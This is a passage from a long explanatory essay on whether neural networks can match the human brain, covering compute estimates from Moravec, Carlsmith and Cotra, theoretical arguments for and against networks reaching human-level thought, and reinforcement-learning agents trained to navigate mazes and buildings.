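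John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers might manage it if someone programmed them well. He added that, by Moravec's own figures, the old computer could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer one in about nine hours. Moravec could therefore, he argued, test whether brute force solved vision by running it on a single picture and waiting for the result.

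This is a strong objection. A slow computer with the right program gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. Moravec's best reply, already in the essay, is that researchers need fast computers to find the right program, because they can then try out rival schemes and build on whatever works. His own experience with the Cart supports him. He had the complete system ready only two weeks before the laboratory was due to move. He could test it mostly between 2 and 6 in the morning, when few others were using the computer, and he completed three full runs.

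### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's estimate is best known in its 1998 form. The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and researchers understand it better than most of the nervous system. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
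3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.
4. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. To buy 100 million MIPS for the same money, computers have to double in power for their price between 26 and 27 times. If each doubling takes 18 months, that takes 40 years and ends in 2030.

The last step simplifies Moravec's method. He extended a chart of 150 computers built since 1900 and concluded that home computers would have the power of a human brain before 2030. The date depends heavily on how fast computing power doubles. He reported doubling times of two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1990, computers would match the brain in 2017 if their power doubled every year, or in 2043 if it doubled every two years.

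Moravec put numbers on the claim that time and money are enough to reach the level of the brain, and he treated the two as interchangeable. A government in a hurry could pay billions for the computing power at once, while everyone else could wait until it cost $1,000.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-equal match seemed to confirm the estimate. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If his figure for the brain had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as reasonable. His scaling from retina to brain is also imprecise. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, as he explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution*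 (2004). He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got a figure ten times higher.

The same article traces how his forecasts changed:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | late 1990s |
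| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The 1970s forecasts depended on funding that never came. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec called the request for billions implausible. The later forecasts have held up well as predictions about hardware. By 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, ten times what he had expected for that price. That works out to 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, so the 1998 forecast will come true if prices halve every three years until 2030. A chip reaches these speeds only on the repetitive arithmetic that networks use, which is less demanding than what Moravec meant by instructions. But even if the comparison is off by a factor of two or three, the date would move by only a few years.

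His predictions about what robots would do with the power were much less accurate. In 1991 he expected a billion operations per second to be enough for the first "universal robots", which would clean bathrooms, assemble machinery and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. By 2004 his company, Seegrid, was building vehicles with about that much computing power on board. They could steer themselves by sight, an advance on the Cart, but no universal robot followed.

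Moravec made the opposite mistake about money. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap. But he also predicted that large computers "at the factory" would learn from big collections of examples and that manufacturers would copy the results into many small machines. Companies now work in much this way, and they can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run because they can sell the result to many customers.

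### Four ways to estimate the brain's compute

The most thorough estimate is still Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. The minimum might be far lower, since the brain is only one way of doing these tasks.

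Carlsmith relies most on a "mechanistic" method, which counts the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. A neuron fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this much computing power would probably also cover learning and the processes that determine when a neuron fires.

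Moravec used what Carlsmith calls the "functional" method, which estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from a part that computers can imitate. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and movement; it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, for example. Networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, and scaling that up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. A version based on the visual cortex starts from a network that classifies photographs using about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. It gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain, but depends on guesses that Carlsmith calls "very made-up", such as how much of the visual cortex is working on that task.

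The "limit" method starts from energy. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer on the same power supply could do about 10²¹ FLOP per second. In theory a system can compute while erasing hardly any bits, so this figure is not a strict upper bound on what the brain does. Several experts nevertheless told Carlsmith that matching the brain would take far less.

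Carlsmith only sketches the "communication" method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information. One such estimate puts the brain at or below a single 2020 graphics chip (10¹⁴ FLOP per second). Another gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. The agreement between methods is weaker than it looks, because most of them assume that researchers know which of the brain's activities matter. Still, Moravec's calculation from one small piece of tissue came within a factor of ten of the 10¹⁵ figure.

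### A lifetime of compute, and Cotra's anchors

A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain has by then done the equivalent of

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times as much. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for that run, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Even at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the training run was still five times larger. Language models of this size outdo most adults at some tasks and are worse than children at others, so exceeding the estimate of a brain's lifetime computation has not by itself produced a model that matches the brain across all tasks.

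One possible reason is that a newborn's brain does not start from random weights, because evolution has already shaped it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to allow for this in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She used six "anchors", each a different guess at the compute needed to train a system that could do so:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human upbringing.
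- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a network that uses about as much compute as a brain but learns as inefficiently as today's networks. They differ in how long the network must work before anyone can tell whether it did well, which might be seconds for predicting a word and years for running a project. They range from roughly 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP.

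Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, added assumptions about prices, spending and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. By then she thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to cause the transformation, and that training on short tasks might be enough to produce such AI.

Others have questioned the anchors themselves. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* collects criticisms of the largest one and estimates how much each would change it. These criticisms can raise or lower the estimate. The 10⁴¹ FLOP figure covers only nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. On the other hand, evolution was not directed at intelligence, and a search that was could need far less compute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole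 approach in 2021, arguing that engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains, so the compute evolution used is no guide to how much they will need.

The anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 10¹⁷. Today's largest training run has passed the lowest anchor but would have to be 200 trillion times larger to reach the highest. Because the range is so wide, the forecast date depends mostly on how much weight a person gives each anchor, which is a judgement about how efficiently machines learn.

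### The objection from single neurons

All these figures could be far too low if a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, and needed a network several layers deep. Carlsmith calculates that imitating every neuron in this way could take 10²¹ FLOP per second. That is 10¹⁰ for each neuron, a million times his central estimate. Resources would then be a limit again, because a lifetime would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the largest known training run, and would cost about $1.4 trillion on the same assumptions about price.

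One reply is that the 10²¹ figure measures the computing power needed for that particular imitation. The researchers showed that a deep network can copy a neuron, but nobody has shown that a model needing less computation would fail. Another reply is that doing a system's job usually takes less computation than copying its every part. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, for example, would take vastly more computation than adding two numbers. Moravec had anticipated this second point. His estimate allowed each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he agreed was probably too little to simulate a real one. He meant it for programs that do the work of a thousand neurons together without copying any of them.

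The brain also signals through slow-acting chemicals, cells other than neurons, and electric fields. Carlsmith doubts that these add much, because they are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary signals between neurons. A sceptic can answer that there are many such mechanisms and only one has to matter. Measuring what neurons compute in a living, behaving animal would decide the issue, but Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists can't yet do this reliably.

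### Why equal compute does not mean equal ability

Even if the estimate of 10¹⁵ is exactly right, a computer of that speed would still need the right software, so McCarthy's objection applies to it as much as it did to the machines of 1976. By Moravec's count, Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the brain's power, but it could not have used its chess chips to play checkers.

Training produces a neural network's software. Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train. Training also takes experience. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played almost 5 million games against itself, more than any human player has time for. A company could therefore own a computer fast enough to run a brain-level network and still lack the compute or the data to train one. Even with both, training might arrive at the wrong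 weights, as it often does with parity.

Operations per second also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, which often limit a system before its processing speed does. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large simulation of the brain, storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

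## Arguments that networks can compute anything, and arguments that they can never match a mind, 1961 to today

A neural network needs the right weights, however fast the computer is. Around 1990, mathematicians proved that suitable weights exist for an enormous range of tasks. Since 1961, others have argued that no program, or no program that learns from data, could ever match a human mind. If either side's argument were as strong as its supporters claim, it would settle much of the dispute without experiments.

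### One hidden layer is enough for any continuous function

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function, meaning one whose graph has no jumps. Suppose the function f takes n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the largest error allowed is ε. Then there is some number m of hidden units, and some setting of the weights, for which the network

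F(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in that range. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, as in backpropagation. Each w is a hidden unit's list of input weights, each b its bias and each v its weight in the final sum. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem in the same year. According to the Wikipedia article *Universal approximation theorem*, Hornik showed in 1991 that networks owe this power to their layers and not to the particular curve.

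Two units show why it works. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and one input, take

bump(x) = σ(100(x − 0.4)) − σ(100(x − 0.6))

At x = 0.5 the first unit outputs almost 1 and the second almost 0, so the difference is 0.9999. At 0.3 both are close to 0 and at 0.7 both are close to 1, so the difference is less than 0.0001. The pair therefore produces a bump between 0.4 and 0.6. Ten such bumps side by side, each 0.1 wide and as high as x² at the bump's midpoint, match the curve x² to within about 0.1, provided the last bump ends slightly beyond 1. A hundred narrower and steeper bumps match it to within about 0.01.

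The theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the network. At ten bumps per input, a network needs 10 billion bumps for ten inputs, and 10⁴⁰⁰ for the 400 light sensors of the Mark I. Many functions need far fewer units than this crude method uses, but the theorem doesn't identify which functions those are. It also gives no way of finding the weights by training. In the example, a person who already knew the shape of the curve chose the weights.

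It also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range. If the input is 2, the network of bumps outputs 0 instead of 4, because every bump ends before 2. More examples between 0 and 1 would not help. Most modern networks use units whose output continues in a straight line instead of levelling off, but a straight line also soon diverges from x².

### A network that can run any program

The network in Cybenko's theorem has a fixed number of inputs, so one built for 20 digits can't take 21. A recurrent network can, because it takes the digits one at a time and feeds its units' outputs back as inputs at the next step. For example, the small network that computes XOR can take its own previous output as one input and the next digit of the string as the other. Its output is then the single bit that the left-to-right method keeps, so a handful of units can compute parity for strings of any length.

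In theory, a recurrent network can carry out any procedure that a computer program can. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that a recurrent network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to write on, and that can run any program written on the tape. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992), they cut the number of units to about 1,000 and showed that the network need not be much slower than the machine it simulates.

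A finite network can hold an unlimited tape because a single fraction can have unlimited digits. One way is to write the fraction in base four, using the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. The symbols 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base four, which is 55/64. To read the first symbol, the network multiplies the fraction by 4 and subtracts 2, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1, which here gives 1. To remove the symbol, it multiplies the fraction by 4 and subtracts the first digit, 3, which leaves 0.13 in base four, the code for 0, 1. Each step is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is what a unit computes. Two such fractions, one for each side of the machine's current position, can hold the whole tape.

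But every symbol takes up two binary digits of the fraction, so the proof requires numbers of unlimited precision. A standard 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, enough for 12 symbols. With fixed precision, the network has a finite number of possible states, which is enough for parity but not for reachability on maps of every size. A laptop's memory is also finite, but its owner can add more and run the same program. Adding memory to this network would require more precise arithmetic in every unit that stores the tape.

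*Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) went further by letting the weights be any real numbers. Such networks can compute things no Turing machine can, because the endless digits of a single weight could list the answers to questions that no program can answer. Nobody knows how to build a part that stores endless digits, or how training would find them.

So the theorems remove one objection, that networks as such lack the power to represent a task. Later researchers asked whether transformers with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers have that power.

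### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the most influential philosophical criticism of networks in the 1980s, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They noted that human abilities come in related groups. Anyone who can understand "Anna loves Ben" can also understand "Ben loves Anna". They called this systematicity, and explained it by saying that the mind builds both thoughts from the same symbols by the same rules. In a network with one unit for each thought, a designer could include one thought and leave out the other, so systematicity would be a coincidence if minds were networks of that kind.

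They accepted that a network can be systematic by running a symbolic system, much as a chip runs a program, but thought that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would be a detail of the hardware. *Systematicity redux* puts this as a dilemma for connectionists, who explain thought by networks. Their theory fails if networks can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to symbolic theories if networks explain it by running a language of symbols.

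Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma matters to psychologists but hardly affects anyone who only wants a network that performs as well as a brain, because a network that runs a symbolic system is still a network. It leaves engineers with the question of whether training on ordinary examples would produce such a system.

Connectionists replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn in several ways. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1990 that their argument, if sound, would apply to every network, including those that run symbolic systems, which they themselves considered systematic. Others rejected the assumption that a network uses one unit for each thought. If a network represents a thought as a pattern over many units, "Anna loves Ben" and "Ben loves Anna" can share most of their parts, and what the network learns about one may carry over to the other, though only experiments could settle whether it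 does.

In 1998, the psychologist Gary Marcus described a network he had trained to copy binary numbers. Every number in training was even, so the last digit was always 0. The network could copy new even numbers, but given 1111, it answered 1110, where a person would answer 1111. Each output unit had its own weights, so what the other units learned about copying could not affect the unit for the last digit, which had only been trained to output 0. Marcus argued that people learn the rule "the output is the input", with a variable that can stand for anything. In 1999, he and his colleagues reported that even seven-month-old babies, after hearing two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", could tell that pattern from a different one when both were made of entirely new syllables.

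One reply is that the network can use the same weights for every digit. Whatever it learns about the first digit then holds for the last, so it copies 1111 correctly. Image networks share weights across positions in this way. Marcus could answer that the designer has put in by hand what he said was missing, an operation that applies to any position. He'd be right, but then his experiment shows a limit of one design, which a different design removes.

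In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity by training recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were almost perfect on randomly selected new commands. But when the training data included "jump" only on its own, they got about 1 per cent of combinations such as "jump twice" right, even though they had seen "twice" with other verbs many times.

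Five years later, Lake and Baroni changed the training and got a very different result. They gave a small transformer about 100,000 tiny made-up languages. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", and in the next the same words meant other things. For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to carry out a new instruction. Because the meanings kept changing, it could do well only by learning how to work out a language from examples and combine its words. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. On a test with a new language, people gave the answer that the rules required about 81 per cent of the time, and the network about 82 per cent. The researchers had trained the network partly to imitate typical human mistakes, so a perfect score was not the aim.

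This is good evidence against the idea that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic, but weaker evidence on extrapolation. A similar network, trained on the older commands, handled new combinations such as "jump twice" almost without error but failed completely when the right answer was longer than any in its training data.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument is meant to apply to every computer program, regardless of its design or training. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

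It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that for any formal system covering ordinary arithmetic, one can write a sentence G, about numbers, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That amounts to proving the opposite of G, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system, meaning one that never contradicts itself, therefore cannot prove G, and so G is true.

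Lucas used this to argue that no program can match a mathematician. Suppose a program can prove everything a certain mathematician can prove. It corresponds to a formal system, which has its own sentence G. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but the program can't prove it. The same argument applies to any other program. The forum essay *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not rely on "a knowably sound calculation procedure".

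The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that the mathematician has to know the system is consistent before asserting G. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. It may be possible to know that a short list of axioms is consistent, but it's hard to see how anyone could know this of a system that captures all of a person's mathematical ability, which might run to billions of lines. Even short lists have fooled experts. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that seemed obvious to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

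The word "knowably" leaves a gap in Penrose's argument. Mathematicians might be using a procedure that is sound although nobody can know it is, or one that is sometimes wrong. A trained network would be an example of the second kind, since it has billions of weights that nobody can certify and sometimes gives false answers. Penrose replies that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, so their settled judgements are reliable. Those judgements are usually right, but his argument requires that they always are and that mathematicians know this.

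One can also turn the argument on people. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related modern result, that no AI system can be accurate and trusted and also match people on every problem. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. A simple example illustrates the proof. A program asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop, then does the opposite of the answer, or runs forever if the AI declines. Either answer would be false, so an accurate AI declines and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the AI can work out that the program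 will never stop. The mathematics is sound, but the person's advantage comes from being free to assume that the AI is accurate, which is the same assumption Lucas made about consistency. The theorem does not apply to a system that sometimes makes false claims, as every human being does.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take almost the opposite starting point to Lucas. They grant that human thought is computation and that a program which behaves like a person exists. They argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

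Their formal problem describes an engineer in ideal conditions. A situation s is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The engineer can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes from a source D and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given size K, such that

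Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours would pass as human, guessing works 25 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only a little better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

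This looks like a very low bar. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that it is nevertheless intractable, meaning that no method can clear it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof is by contradiction:

1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved the hardness of a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of strings, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Hirahara showed that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of famously difficult problems.
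2. Suppose a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
3. Give that method the data from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. Test the program it produces on fresh data, and repeat the whole procedure several times. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
5. The learning method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, the supposed learning method can't exist either.

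Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems decoys and predict that strict tests will always expose them. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would also be a fast way to make the whole.

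### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof goes wrong in step 3 because it changes the meaning of D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a source of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any source of data that a fast program could generate. A method that learns from human behaviour may be useless on arbitrary data, so its failure on Perfect-vs-Chance would not be a contradiction.

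He points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the words "human behaviour" could be replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The same proof would then show that no one can train a network to classify those photographs, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even show that a program can't feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

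In Guerzhoy's view, the proof establishes only that no fast method learns from every possible source of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If a cryptographic function scrambles each string to produce its label, for example, no practical method will recover the pattern. Human behaviour is far more regular, and a record of human chess moves has to follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also learn some patterns more readily than others, because of what researchers call inductive biases. One such bias comes from sharing weights across an image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

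Guerzhoy doubts that human behaviour contains the hard cases. A defender of the proof might argue that it does, because people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling kind, but people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, learning the procedure may become easy. If the data leave it out, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning from human behaviour is easy, but to repair the proof, someone would have to describe that behaviour mathematically and show that learning from it is hard.

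I find no way around this objection in the original argument.

The proof as it stands does not support its conclusion. The prediction about today's systems is also hard to reconcile with experience. Language models learn from writing, which is recorded human behaviour, and their replies pass as human far more often than random strings of letters would. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem concerns how the difficulty of learning grows with the size of the situation, so success on short and simple situations doesn't contradict it. But the theorem then doesn't specify the size at which learning must fail, and learning might fail only in situations longer than any a person ever meets.

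Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest still present the theorem as showing that machine learning cannot scale up to human thought.

### What the brain's existence proves

The human brain is a finite physical system, so physics permits a finite system to perform at the level of a brain. Any argument that no finite physical system can reach that level must therefore contain a mistake, even if no one has found it.

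The claim that an artificial network could do what the brain does also assumes that a computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough. If it can, then by Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem some recurrent network can do the same calculation, and finite precision is enough because a life is finite. Penrose rejects the assumption. Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thought may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. This position is consistent with believing that the brain is physical, but it requires the brain to use physical processes that no computer can imitate, and nobody has shown that it does. The main reason to expect such processes was the argument from Gödel's theorem.

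Whether training could find the network is a separate question. Guerzhoy notes that many sceptical arguments are about training, even when they seem to be about what networks can represent. He also argues against claims of intractability by pointing out that evolution produced creatures with human-level language. If that is intractable for any physical process, then either the supposedly hard problems have fast solutions after all, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard belief that these problems have no fast solutions than to accept the coincidence.

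This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that no physical process could feasibly produce a mind. It doesn't answer the narrower claim by van Rooij and colleagues, which is about learning from examples of human behaviour. Evolution had no such examples. It selected animals that survived and reproduced, and Cotra estimates that their nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in the process. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show how likely that success was, because anyone asking the question must be on a planet where evolution produced intelligent beings, even if it failed to do so on almost all others.

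The brain's abilities are also no evidence that any particular artificial design could match them. The brain's connections form loops and keep changing as it learns throughout life. A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and its weights normally stay the same once training ends. So a task that a transformer can't do in a single forward pass could still be easy for a brain.

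## Networks that learned to find their way, 2016 to 2026

Training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Navigating an unfamiliar place is a good test of whether training can find them, because hand-written programs did it so badly. The Stanford Cart, which ran one such program, took about five hours to cover 20 metres. Since 2016 researchers have trained networks to find their way from camera images, with no rules for avoiding obstacles and usually no map.

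### Learning from rewards

Backpropagation compares an output with the right answer, but nobody can list the right move for every spot in every house. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. The network, which they call an agent, tries out moves, and a program awards it points for progress. If a move earns more points than expected, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical setup. The agent starts at a random point in a digital copy of a real building and has to reach a spot such as "5 m north, 10 m east". At every step it receives a 256 × 256 pixel image that shows either colour or the distance to each surface. A simulated GPS and compass also give it the goal's position relative to its own. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

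The reward for each step is

reward = reduction in distance to the goal − 0.01

The program measures the distance along the shortest walkable route, so the agent earns nothing by pressing against a wall with the goal behind it. It earns 0.24 points for a step of 0.25 metres along the route and loses 0.01 points for a turn. When it stops, it gets a bonus of up to 2.5 points for a successful and efficient trip.

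The network also estimates how many points it will collect from where it is. Suppose it estimates 5 points at a doorway, turns left and then collects 7. That is 2 more than it estimated, so training raises the probability of turning left in similar situations. If it had collected only 3, training would have lowered that probability. The training method caps how far one round of updates can shift these probabilities, because a few lucky runs could otherwise ruin a good strategy.

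Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed the standard score, called SPL, for "success weighted by path length". Over N runs it is

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ the length of the agent's own. Take three runs in which the shortest route is 10 metres. In the first the agent walks exactly 10 metres and scores 1. In the second it walks 12.5 metres and scores 0.8. In the third it stops in the wrong room and scores 0. Its success rate is 67 per cent and its SPL is 0.6.

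A run counts as a success only if the agent itself signals that it has arrived, so passing close to the goal by luck is not enough. Anderson and colleagues thought 0.5 would be a good score in a complicated building the agent had never been in. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the measure doesn't penalise an agent for pausing or turning on the spot, and that the shortest route is not always the fastest.

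### Mazes in 2016

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues trained agents in mazes that looked like a computer game. The agent received colour images of 84 × 84 pixels and had eight actions, such as accelerating or turning slightly. The goal was worth 10 points, and pieces of fruit along the way were worth 1 or 2. Each time the agent reached the goal, it restarted somewhere else in the maze and had to find the goal again, as many times as it could before time ran out.

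Such rewards are rare, so training on them alone is slow. The researchers added exercises with more frequent feedback, such as estimating how far away things in the image were. When the goal stayed in the same place, agents trained on the distance exercise scored 125 per cent of a professional game player's score in a small maze and 116 per cent in a large one. When the goal moved between episodes, they scored 91 per cent in the small maze and 59 per cent in the large one. These figures average the best five of 64 training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance.

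A network with no memory of earlier steps still reached 83 per cent of the human score in the small maze with a fixed goal, because the layout never changed and training had in effect stored that maze in the weights. Moving goals were a better test. In the small maze, the best kind of agent averaged 14 seconds to find the goal the first time and 7 seconds on later trips, so it was using what it had found on the first trip. In the large maze, it took about 15 seconds every time.

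### Grid-like units

Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells. Each fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor, and the spacing of the pattern differs between groups of cells. This code makes it easy to work out the direct line to a goal. For example, if one group's pattern repeats every 3 metres along a corridor and another's every 5, then at 7 metres the groups register 1 and 2, the remainders after dividing 7 by 3 and by 5. At a goal 11 metres along, they register 2 and 1. Subtracting the current values from the goal's gives 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, which on a cycle of 5 is the same as 4. The only distance below 15 metres with those remainders is 4 metres, so the goal is 4 metres away.

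In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network would develop such a code. They trained a recurrent network to track its position in a 2.2-metre square using only its own speed and turning. Mammals do this when they move in the dark, according to DeepMind (2018), where most of the team worked. After 15 seconds of wandering, the network's estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. In one of its layers, 129 of the 512 units had grid-like patterns. The researchers repeated the training 100 times and got similar proportions, but only if they switched off a random half of that layer's units at every step.

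The researchers then built this network into an agent and trained it in mazes that were new in every episode, some with doors that opened and closed at random. The agent reached the goal more often than a human expert. Unlike the comparison agents, it could handle mazes larger than any it had trained in, and it took shorter routes when they opened up. When the researchers gave it the grid code of a different place as its goal, it went straight there and circled. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed its navigation more than silencing other units.

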